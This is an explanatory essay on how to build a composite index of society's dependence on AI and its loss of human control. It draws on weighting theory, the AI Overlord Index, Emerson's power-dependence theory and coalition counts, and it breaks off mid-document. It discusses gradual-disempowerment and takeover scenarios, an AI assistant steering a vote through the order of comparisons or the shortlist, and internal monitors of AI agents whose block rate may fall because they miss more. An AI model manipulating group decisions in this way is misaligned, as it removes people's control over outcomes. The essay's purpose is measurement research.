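# Building a composite index of society's dependence on AI without arbitrary weights

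## What a composite index is and who has tried to build one for AI

A composite index is one number computed from several measurements that have no common unit. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines figures on health, education and living standards into a single score for each country. Other composite indices cover competitiveness, sustainability and technological achievement. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 such indices in use.

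An indicator is a measured series that goes into an index, such as the share of firms that use AI. Builders usually group indicators into dimensions, each of which covers one aspect of the subject and gets its own sub-score. Indicators in different units, such as a percentage of firms and a sum of dollars, cannot be added directly. Gross domestic product can combine haircuts and steel because both have prices, which buyers and sellers have already set and which serve as weights. Loss of human control has no market price, so the builder of a composite index has to put every indicator on a common scale, typically 0 to 100, and then decide how much each one counts.

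The most common way of combining the results is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a score on the common scale and each w is its weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. If two dimensions score 60 and 20, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give an index of 50. Swapping the weights lowers the index to 30, though the scores are the same. The weights therefore set an exchange rate between dimensions. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, one point on the first dimension raises the index as much as three points on the second.

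The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building a composite index. The builder defines the concept, selects data, fills in missing values, studies how the indicators move together, puts them on one scale, and weights and combines them. The builder then tests how far the result depends on those choices, goes back to the underlying data to see what drives the score, compares the index with other measures, and presents it. The handbook treats this as a craft with no universally accepted rules, in which an index is justified by its fitness for its purpose and its acceptance by peers.

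Some statisticians would not combine indicators into an index at all. The handbook quotes Sharpe, who in 2004 described two camps, the aggregators and the non-aggregators. The aggregators think that a single summary number can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and, through the press, of policymakers. The non-aggregators would publish only a dashboard, a set of indicators side by side, mainly because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The handbook does not try to settle the dispute.

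### Why anyone would want one number for dependence on AI

A composite index is attractive because of a worry called gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens productive and represented than one that lives on taxes from their work. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people wherever AI does the job better or more cheaply, which reduces the need for human participation. People's deliberate control then weakens too, since a strike achieves little where machines can do the work. Losses in one system spread to the others, for example when companies that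 gain from automation spend the proceeds on influencing law and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Eventually, people would no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and the paper argues that this loss could be effectively irreversible.

Ordinary statistics could miss such a process. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which output grows quickly and people become richer in absolute terms but play a shrinking part in economic decisions. They call for new measurements: AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI; the proportion of widely consumed culture created by people; and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They also concede that many of the systems they want to measure have no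 outside reference point. Their list is closer to a dashboard than to an index, with separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics, and others for the feedback between them.

The argument for reducing such a list to one number is practical. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues point to indices in other fields that changed what policymakers discuss. The Human Development Index, for example, shifted attention from income towards health and education. A single score is also easy to report and follow over time. This is useful for a process that is dangerous because it is slow, provided the score tracks that process.

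Whether the process is under way is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two of the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that all accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while human power declines. An index could in principle provide evidence on whether human power is declining. Its designer could also build that decline into the index by counting every advance in AI as a loss for people.

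### Indices that measure something else, and a few that come close

Most existing AI indices measure something other than society's dependence on AI. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* reviews nine of them and sorts them into two broad groups, with three belonging to both. One group measures how far countries have developed or adopted AI, or how ready they are to do so. The other covers governance, ethics and democratic values. Seven of the nine produce an overall score, but their weighting methods differ. Oxford Insights' index of government readiness gives every indicator, dimension and pillar equal weight, while Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool has default weights chosen by its own team, which users can change.

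The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measures how ready countries are to use AI, which is very different from dependence, meaning how much people would lose, and for how long, if AI disappeared. The index covers 174 countries and averages four dimensions, whose indicators include fixed telephone lines per 100 inhabitants and the reliability of the post. These may well help a country use AI one day, but a country could score near the top and still lose very little if every AI system stopped tomorrow.

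The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a governance index, records whether countries have frameworks, government initiatives and civil society activity for responsible AI. By its own account, it does not assess whether these measures work or how AI systems affect human rights or democratic government in practice. Such an index could supply data on formal rules for a measure of lost human control, but it could not replace that measure.

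The AI Power Disparity Index is closer to the subject. Kim and colleagues start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. For each pair of actors, they propose to record A's resources, the means by which A uses them, the aspects of B's behaviour that A can affect, how much A can change the odds of each action, and the costs to both sides. Their starting list has four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. For instance, a technology company that funds university research has money as its resource and grants as its means, and it can affect the research agenda.

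So far this is a concept with no computed scores. A panel of experts would decide its content by the Delphi method, in which facilitators question participants anonymously, send back a summary of the answers, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Anonymity matters more than usual here because a panel on power would include both employees of large technology companies and representatives of civil society groups, who might otherwise defer to them. The panel would have to agree on the actors, dimensions, indicators, data sources and even the output format.

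The design limits what the index could show about dependence in two ways. First, it tracks the power that some people and organisations hold over others through AI, and deliberately excludes the power of the algorithms themselves. Second, it is only partly an index in the usual sense. The paper rejects a single absolute figure for an actor's total power and warns that the dimensions may not be measurable on a common scale, so the planned output is a profile for each actor, a set of ratings for each pair of actors, and a written report.

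*AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) proposes a much simpler index, the Autonomy Index. It is meant to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far people have handed operational decisions to AI within a given infrastructure. The formula is (D + E + R + M) / 4, where D is the proportion of operational decisions that the system executes without human override, E is autonomy in execution, R is real-time adaptation, and M is the model's capacity to modify itself. The equal weights assume that a given gain in self-modification matters exactly as much as the same gain in decisions executed without override, so they are less neutral than they look. The index also covers only a single infrastructure, so a figure for society would need a further rule for combining many of them.

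An anonymous website, the AI Dominance Monitor, scores the whole world every day in four areas: labour, the military, government and the media. It uses an AI model, Claude Sonnet, to run web searches and classify the results, and only confirmed events and data points may change a score. A score of 50 means that AI is significant but people keep dominant control, and 90 means near-total dominance by AI. The site is a hobbyist project and not an authoritative measure of how much control people have lost, but it does define what points on its scale mean.

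### The AI Overlord Index, step by step

The most worked-out attempt at a single running number is the monthly index from the Bureau of AI, a website on AI governance and model risk management. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) puts AI's takeover at 40.5 out of 100 for October 2026 and projects the "end of human control" for December 2031. The index groups twelve measures into five dimensions. Each measure runs from 0 (its level on November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT) to 100 (the point at which AI would effectively be in charge). The score depends heavily on where the builder places that upper anchor, the real-world value that counts as 100.

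Anyone can see the scores and the weights, but readers must fill in a form, at no charge, to open ten of the issue's eleven sections, including "Why these weights" and "How the number is made".

| Dimension | Lead finding for October 2026 | Weight | Score | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | AI agents opened 1.9 million code changes on GitHub | 32% | 65.3 | 20.9 |
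| What AI can do | None of 10 newly scored models beat the earlier best | 22% | 51.0 | 11.2 |
| How much we lean on it | One in four US businesses use AI | 20% | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| What AI broke | Courts have caught AI-made-up material 2,282 times since ChatGPT's launch | 14% | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| Money and compute | Big Tech spent $202 billion on buildings and machines in one quarter | 12% | 54.3 | 6.5 |
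| **Before brakes** | | **100%** | | **45.9** |
| **After brakes (gauge at 39.2)** | | | | **40.5** |

The last column multiplies each score by its weight, and the five products sum to 45.9. Nearly half of that total comes from a single dimension. The weights also determine how much a change in each score moves the total. In October the score for money and compute rose by 3.4 points, more than any other, and added 0.4 to the total, while a 2.4-point rise in what AI does on its own added 0.8. The score for how much we lean on AI, the dimension closest to dependence, fell by 0.1. That dimension's lead finding concerns how many businesses use AI, which doesn't show how badly they would fare without it.

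The "brakes" gauge, which represents AI rules in force, then lowers the total. The published figures fit a formula in which the percentage reduction is 0.3 times the gauge. With the gauge at 39.2, the total falls by 11.8%, from 45.9 to 40.5. This formula is inferred from the figures, but it reproduces all 13 monthly values from October 2025 to October 2026 within rounding. A change in the gauge can outweigh a month of change in the rest of the index. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the total before brakes rose from 33.5 to 34.2, but the headline figure fell from 30.3 to 30.2 because the gauge rose from 31.7 to 39.0.

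If the inferred rule is right, even a perfect gauge of 100 would remove only 30% of the total. With the gauge at its present level, the headline figure would reach 100 only if the total before brakes reached about 113, so the dimensions would on average have to pass the point where AI is already in charge. If scores stop at 100, the headline figure can't rise above 88 at that gauge level, so it can't reach the score that represents the end of human control.

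The date comes from a straight line. The index stood at 29.0 in October 2025 and 40.5 a year later, a rise of 11.5 points. At that pace the remaining distance takes

(100 − 40.5) / 11.5 = 5.2 years,

which leads to December 2031. The same sum on the totals before brakes, with 54.1 points to go at 13.8 a year, gives the Bureau of AI's second date, September 2030, for a world with no AI rules in force.

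Because the projection divides by the pace, the date can move in the opposite direction to the index. In October the index rose by 0.8 points, yet the projected date moved a month later, because the rise over the latest 12 months was slightly smaller than the rise over the 12 months to September. Over longer periods the effect is large. From October 2024 to October 2025 the index climbed from 8.9 to 29.0, and the same calculation on those figures would have put the end of human control in April 2029. Some of that climb may come from new measures, which join the index when their data begins. The index jumped from 11.5 to 15.0 in January 2025, when figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to AI models, first became available. Using the average pace since November 2022 would give a date of July 2032.

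These sums are all correct, but each depends on numbers that somebody chose: the value that counts as 100, the 32% for what AI does on its own, the 0.3 that seems to control the brakes, and the 12 months that set the pace. Which of these numbers could defensibly have been different, and how much would that have changed the index and its date?

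## Deciding what the index should measure

Nobody can judge whether 32% is a fair weight for a dimension until the builder has said what the whole number measures. Labels such as "reliance on AI" or "AI takeover" often cover four quantities that need separate names:

- *Use* is how much people and organisations employ AI.
- *Dependence* is what they would lose if AI disappeared.
- *Supplier dependence* is the share of that loss that one supplier, or a few, could cause alone.
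- *Lost human control* is the reduction in people's ability to decide outcomes and to reverse decisions made by AI.

These often rise together, but invented cases show that each can be high while the others are low. For example, use alone would be high if 100 million people made birthday cards with AI every week. A dozen free programs would do the job equally well, and if all of them vanished, people would go back to buying cards.

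Suppose ten electricity companies use AI to balance the grid from second to second. Each company trained its own model and runs it on its own machines, so no outside supplier can switch it off. Engineers at each company set the model's targets and can overrule any instruction it gives, so people remain in charge. Society still depends on this AI, even though few organisations use it, because without it the companies would have to cut off customers for weeks. Manual methods can't cope with so many solar panels and batteries.

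Suppose only a few hundred translators in a country use AI, all through the same company's model. Without it, they would each lose a few hours a week, so the country's overall dependence is low, but its supplier dependence is high because one company could cause the entire loss. For this reason, the definition measures supplier dependence as a share of the total loss. In dollars, it could never be high where overall dependence is low, since losing one supplier can't cost more than losing all of them.

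Finally, an entrenched law might let an AI system set interest rates and forbid anyone to overrule it. The central bank built the system itself, and the system makes eight decisions a year. The bank's economists could take over tomorrow without any economic loss, but the law doesn't let them.

The central bank has handed over far fewer decisions than the electricity companies but has lost more control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction between delegating decisions and losing control. It argues that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

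Supplier dependence can also lead to lost control. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that if a few companies' models act on everyone's behalf, a few decision-makers may in effect replace millions. Power could then end up with a small group of people, or humans could lose it altogether. Whoever builds an index of lost human control has to decide whether to count both outcomes or only the second.

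### Dependence as loss on withdrawal

The idea of measuring dependence by what people would lose has roots in sociology. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) says that one actor's dependence on another rises with how much the first wants the things the second helps to provide, and falls with the availability of those things elsewhere. Someone who wants to build a house depends on a lender more if they badly want the house, and less if other lenders would offer the money. A job offer in a distant city reduces an employee's dependence on their current employer less than one across the street, because it is harder to take up. Emerson left the exact form of the function open as an empirical question, so the theory gives an index builder the variables to measure but no rule for combining them.

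Loss on withdrawal supplies one such form:

dependence = value of the results with AI − value of the results with the best remaining alternative

The builder adds the cost of switching and sums the differences in value between the AI service and its fallback over the period. An AI service that produces $100 of value when its fallback would produce $90 creates dependence of $10. A service that produces $30 but has no fallback creates dependence of $30.

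The fallback is what people could do today without AI, which may be much less than they could do before they had it. Suppose a firm wrote 100 reports a month before adopting AI, writes 130 with it, and has let most of its analysts go. If AI vanished, the remaining staff could write 60. Losing AI would cut output by 70 reports a month, even though adopting it added only 30. Studies of productivity gains will therefore understate dependence wherever the fallback has declined.

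Emerson's theory also connects dependence to control. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. Power in this sense is always over someone in particular, so a national total for dependence on AI doesn't show who has power over whom. A company that supplies AI over the internet can threaten to cut off a customer. A customer that runs a model on its own machines doesn't face that threat, though the model may still fail. The two customers could have the same loss on withdrawal and be in very different political positions.

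Suppliers also depend on their customers. Gulati and Sytch (2007) apply Emerson's theory to relations between companies. They distinguish joint dependence, the sum of what each side needs from the other, from the advantage one side has over the other. A supplier that earns most of its income from one government has less leverage than a supplier that could easily do without the contract.

The weaker party in such a relationship can improve its position by wanting less or by cultivating alternatives. An index should therefore include figures on trained staff, tested manual procedures and second suppliers alongside figures on use. Emerson distinguishes these changes from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts its values so that the stronger party's demands hurt less, but remains just as dependent. A survey of whether people feel dominated by AI could thus show an improvement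 when only their feelings had changed.

### A ratio for a single task

For a single task, researchers can compare people's results with and without AI directly. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a Dependency Ratio:

D = performance of the AI alone / performance of the person and the AI together

In Di Santi and Florida's illustration, an operator looking for the cause of a fault is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the two together are right 92% of the time. D is then 0.80 / 0.92, or about 0.87. They classify values from 0.8 to 1 as AI-dominated, though they call the thresholds heuristic.

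The ratio D compares the joint result with what the AI would achieve alone, but measuring dependence requires comparing it with what the person would achieve alone. In the illustration, accuracy would fall from 92% to 70% without the AI, a loss of about 24% of the joint performance. If the operator's unaided accuracy were 30% and the joint and AI-only accuracies stayed the same, the loss would rise to 67%, but D would still be 0.87 because the formula doesn't include the person's unaided performance.

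Di Santi and Florida tested the ratio on 1,000 simulated workers. In one configuration, workers who delegated everything had a D of 1.00, while those who used AI minimally had a D of 1.48 because their results were worse than the AI's. Di Santi and Florida interpret values above 1 as a sign of ineffective integration. An index that used this ratio directly to measure dependence would rank the workers who used AI least as the most dependent.

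Another of the paper's metrics comes closer to measuring dependence. It uses periodic tests with the AI switched off to track how a person's unaided performance changes over time. But a rate of change can also mislead. The average rate was −0.0004 under full delegation, close to the 0.0001 for the other groups, even though people who delegated everything had very little skill left. The rates come from the end of each run, when those people probably had little more skill to lose. An index should therefore record both the level and the trend of unaided performance.

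### Counting who can decide

Tests of skill can't show who has the final say. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, addresses this question using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux's model starts from decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a collective choice whenever they all want the same thing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways people lose their say. People can drop out of decision-making roles, AI systems can gain decision-making power of their own, and AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide.

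For example, if a committee of five humans votes by majority, any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Seats in each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, with two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
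| Two people and three copies of one model that always agree | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Abolishing two seats leaves all the power with people, but with fewer of them. Giving two seats to AI systems changes only the composition of the minimal coalitions, not their number or size. People can then decide without AI only if all three agree, whereas the two AI systems need the support of just one person. Once AI systems hold three seats, they can decide without any person's support.

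If those three seats go to copies of one model that always vote alike, no other group can decide anything. This matches the end state that Moon and Boudreaux derive, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The number of independent models therefore matters as much as the number of AI members.

That condition alone would also fit a committee of five people who decide only by unanimity, since their only decisive coalition is the whole committee. Each of them has a veto, which hardly counts as lost human control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls such groups oligarchies, meaning that their shared preference always prevails and any member can block a decision. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. A monitor therefore has to check who is in the last remaining coalition as well as whether there is only one.

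An AI system can also decide outcomes without having a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters and three options. The first voter ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Suppose the voters compare two options at a time, the winner faces the remaining option, and an AI assistant sets the order. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, A wins in the end, and if A faces C first, B does. The assistant can therefore choose any of the three results, even though every voter is a person who votes freely.

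This trick works only when majority preferences form a cycle. An option that would beat every other option wins in any voting order if it reaches the vote, but an AI assistant that draws up the shortlist can leave it out. Counting seats would miss both kinds of influence, since any two of the three people can still outvote the third. To capture this influence, the builder would have to count coalitions over all the options the committee might have considered. If an option can win only after the AI has shortlisted it, the AI belongs to every coalition that can get it chosen.

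Nobody can list all those options in practice. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching simpler trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many. The override rate is ambiguous because it can fall when people stop checking or when the AI makes fewer mistakes.

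Boudreaux also gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complex and expensive. The last two are forms of dependence. Dependence can thus make a loss of control permanent, and an index that merges dependence with loss of control from the start can't show whether this is happening.

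Coalition counts don't remove the need for weights either. A parish council and a national parliament could have the same proportion of all-human coalitions, but combining them into one figure for society would still require deciding how much more the parliament matters.

### Formative and reflective measures

How a builder can justify the weights depends on how the indicators relate to the quantity the index measures. In a reflective measure, the indicators are effects of one hidden cause. Scores on several vocabulary tests reflect how many words a person knows, so they should rise and fall together, and dropping one test doesn't change what the rest measure. In a formative measure, the components make up the quantity. A household's debt consists of its mortgage, car loan and credit card balances, whether or not these move together, and leaving out the mortgage changes what the total measures.

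For a reflective measure, latent-variable models can derive weights from the correlations between indicators, because an indicator that moves closely with the others is probably a better gauge of the cause they share. For a formative measure, correlations don't show how much a component matters. Emerson similarly writes in a footnote that several practical measures can serve one theoretical concept, and that there is no reason to require their results to correlate.

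Dependence, defined as the loss society would suffer if AI were withdrawn, is formative, meaning that it is made up of the losses in each sector. Suppose the losses that hospitals and banks would suffer without AI have risen together for years, while the loss in freight has changed independently. A method that sets weights from correlations would tend to give freight a low weight, even though a dollar lost in freight adds as much to the total as a dollar lost in banking. Weights for such an index therefore have to come from a judgement about what matters or from a common unit, such as dollars.

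Some ingredients of a formative index may still be reflective. For example, three tests of how well a hospital's radiologists read scans without AI all reflect one skill, so the builder can combine them on statistical grounds before estimating the loss. The builder of the AI Overlord Index would first have to explain what quantity its five dimensions make up.

### Putting every component in one unit

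The best way to avoid arbitrary weights is to express every component in the same natural unit and add them up. For dependence, each component could be the expected loss, in money or in working hours, from a 30-day withdrawal of AI. "Expected" means averaged over the ways the 30 days might go. It doesn't include the probability that a withdrawal will happen, because that would make the index measure risk instead of dependence.

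The builder estimates each sector's value added over 30 days, first with AI and then with the best fallback. Value added is sales minus the cost of purchased inputs, and using it avoids counting the same loss in two sectors. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Advertising | Freight | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 80% | 20% | |
| Value added in 30 days with AI | $1,000 million | $600 million | $1,600 million |
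| Value added in 30 days without AI | $950 million | $420 million | $1,370 million |
| Cost of switching to manual work | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Loss on withdrawal** | **$50 million** | **$200 million** | **$250 million** |
| Loss as a share of value added | 5.0% | 33.3% | 15.6% |

Freight accounts for 80% of the total loss, although AI is four times as common among advertising firms. Nobody had to decide that freight was more important. The overall loss of 15.6% is still a weighted average of advertising's 5.0% and freight's 33.3%, but the weights, 0.625 and 0.375, are the two sectors' shares of value added. Equal weights would have given 19.2%.

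The total can also fall while use rises. If freight companies train dispatchers to plan routes by hand, their loss might halve to $100 million even as the share of these companies using AI doubles to 40%. Dependence would then drop from $250 million to $150 million.

The same unit works for supplier dependence. If the failure of the largest supplier alone would cost $150 million of the original $250 million, supplier dependence is 60%. The shares for individual suppliers need not add up to 100%, because losing one of two interchangeable suppliers costs little even if losing both would cost a great deal.

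Estimating the fallback is the hard part. Outages provide some evidence, but few will resemble losing all AI for a month. The builder also has to model the sectors together. If freight companies and advertising agencies both plan to hire the same 1,000 temporary workers in an emergency, the joint loss will be larger than the sum of the separate estimates.

The measured loss depends on how long AI is assumed to be unavailable. Over a single day, an advertising agency can postpone its work and lose almost nothing. Over a year, a freight company can retrain its staff, so its loss per month shrinks. A 30-day figure alone hides these differences, so the index could also include figures for a day and a year.

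The choice between dollars and hours can also change how much each sector counts. Suppose that replacing the missing AI would take 1.5 million extra hours of work in advertising and 1 million in freight, but that freight would suffer 80% of the financial loss, largely because of idle lorries and spoiled goods. Advertising would then make up 60% of an index measured in hours but 20% of one measured in dollars. Using hours avoids giving a lawyer's time more weight than a care worker's, as dollars would, but it also gives an hour in an operating theatre the same weight as an hour spent on slogans.

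### What money and hours leave out

Some losses have no obvious price. The index's builder can include deaths in hospitals only by putting a value on a life, which brings an ethical judgement back into the formula. Skills that people value for their own sake add little to the index if nobody pays for them.

Political control is the largest omission from an index measured in dollars. Withdrawing AI from the central bank for 30 days would cost nothing, because the economists could set interest rates just as well, so the index would show no problem. It would also miss gradual disempowerment, which, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, could become permanent even while society is materially prosperous. Two rich societies might have identical losses on withdrawal even if only one of them could vote to replace its AI systems.

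Control may have a natural unit, the bit. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power in bits, based on the range of goals the person could attain. Someone who can choose any one of k outcomes and be sure of getting it has log₂ k bits of power. An AI system that cuts the number of such outcomes from eight to two reduces that person's power from 3 bits to 1.

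When success is uncertain, the formula becomes

power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

where each C is the person's chance of attaining one of the goals, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the measure favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham argue for a ζ of 2. Leaving delay aside, a person with an even chance of attaining whichever of four outcomes they pursue has 0 bits of power if ζ is 2, and 0.5 bits if it is 1.5. Two outcomes that the person can be sure of give 1 bit in either case.

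The paper proposes this measure as part of an objective for AI systems to pursue, and using it as a social statistic would require further choices. The formula treats all goals alike, so a choice among eight restaurants is worth 3 bits and the choice between keeping a government and dismissing it is worth 1. An index builder who finds this absurd has to correct it by deciding which goals to list, and that decision has the same effect as a weight. Adding up the power of different people requires another parameter, which sets how much the measure favours those who have little power.

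Having a unit for control also doesn't settle how to combine control with dependence. A builder could publish the two separately, with dependence in dollars and control in bits or coalition counts. Merging them into one score requires deciding how many dollars of dependence are as bad as a given loss of control.

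## Choosing indicators and putting them on one scale

None of the main public data series in 2026 records what a country would lose in 30 days without AI, or who could overrule an AI system's decisions, so an index builder has to use proxies. The OECD handbook advises builders to start from what they want to measure, not from the available data. Where the right figure is missing, it allows a proxy, such as the number of employees with access to a computer in place of the number who use one, but the builder should check its accuracy as far as the data permit.

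### Business surveys

The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37%.

The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on the wording of the survey question. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in any business function, and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that used AI in areas such as marketing and finance, which the old question missed. The European Union's survey, which asks about eight named technologies and any business purpose,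 finds about five times as many users as it finds for production alone. Applying that ratio to the US figure of 7% for early 2025 gives an estimate of 34%, twice what the new US question found.

Measured AI use also depends on the unit counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work.

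All these figures measure use. A firm where one person drafts adverts with a chatbot and a freight company that can't plan a route without AI both count as AI users. Asking firms how long they could keep serving their customers if AI stopped working tomorrow would provide some evidence on dependence.

### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can see what people do with their products. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, found more than 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of sampled conversations. In just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, people were learning, refining a task or getting feedback. Use was mostly automated among customers who connect their own software to Claude. The data Anthropic released with the report also cover how much autonomy people give Claude and how often it succeeds.

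Other studies cover particular groups. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an AI agent through complex technical work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions.

Such data reveal more about delegation than a yes-or-no survey does, but they describe only one company's customers. If programmers moved to a rival, the share of coding in Claude's traffic would fall even if AI wrote as much code as before. The records also stop when a customer leaves, so they can't show whether that person switched to another model, did the work by hand or gave up, and measuring dependence requires that information.

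### Measures of automated AI research

AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers this, along with the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it entirely alone.

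People who supervise a task can still take it back, so the index shouldn't count the 26% as lost human control. The figure also doesn't show whether they would know how to do the task themselves. The oversight data are more directly related to human control but hard to interpret. A monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. If that rate falls, agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

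In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that would fill some of these gaps. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. This gap can widen even if every AI system obeys its instructions, because AI may produce code faster than people can review it. The metrics include how researchers spend their time, how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric is enough, and say that commercially sensitive ones might be shared only with auditors or governments.

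An outside assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, comes closer to measuring dependence. METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, losing AI would cut the pace to 1.2, a loss of 40%. But METR's estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, which would put the loss anywhere from 7% to 52%. The calculation also assumes that researchers could still work as well without AI as they did before.

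The share of code that AI writes is easier to obtain but less informative. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A contributor to the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. The same objection applies to the 1.9 million code changes in the AI Overlord Index.

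### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that AI was weakening individuals' control over their own beliefs and choices. By its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the study mainly rates the potential for these three distortions.

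One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on four levels, from none to severe. It also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: treating AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability.

| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations |
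| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

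In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard for such rare events. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076%. But actual harm is probably more common than the table suggests, because people who regret following AI's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

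The study also found that moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend comes from conversations on which users sent feedback, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

The scale for reliance and dependency runs from people who treat AI as one tool among many to people who can't function without it, but it picks up only what people reveal in a conversation. Someone who couldn't file a tax return without AI, but never mentions it, would probably score "none". Sharma and colleagues also don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless it affects how people perceive, judge or act on their values. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars after getting GPS isn't disempowered in their sense, but does depend on GPS. Their study is therefore better evidence on individual control than on dependence, and it can't show who has the final say in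 a central bank or a parliament.

### Counting the same thing twice

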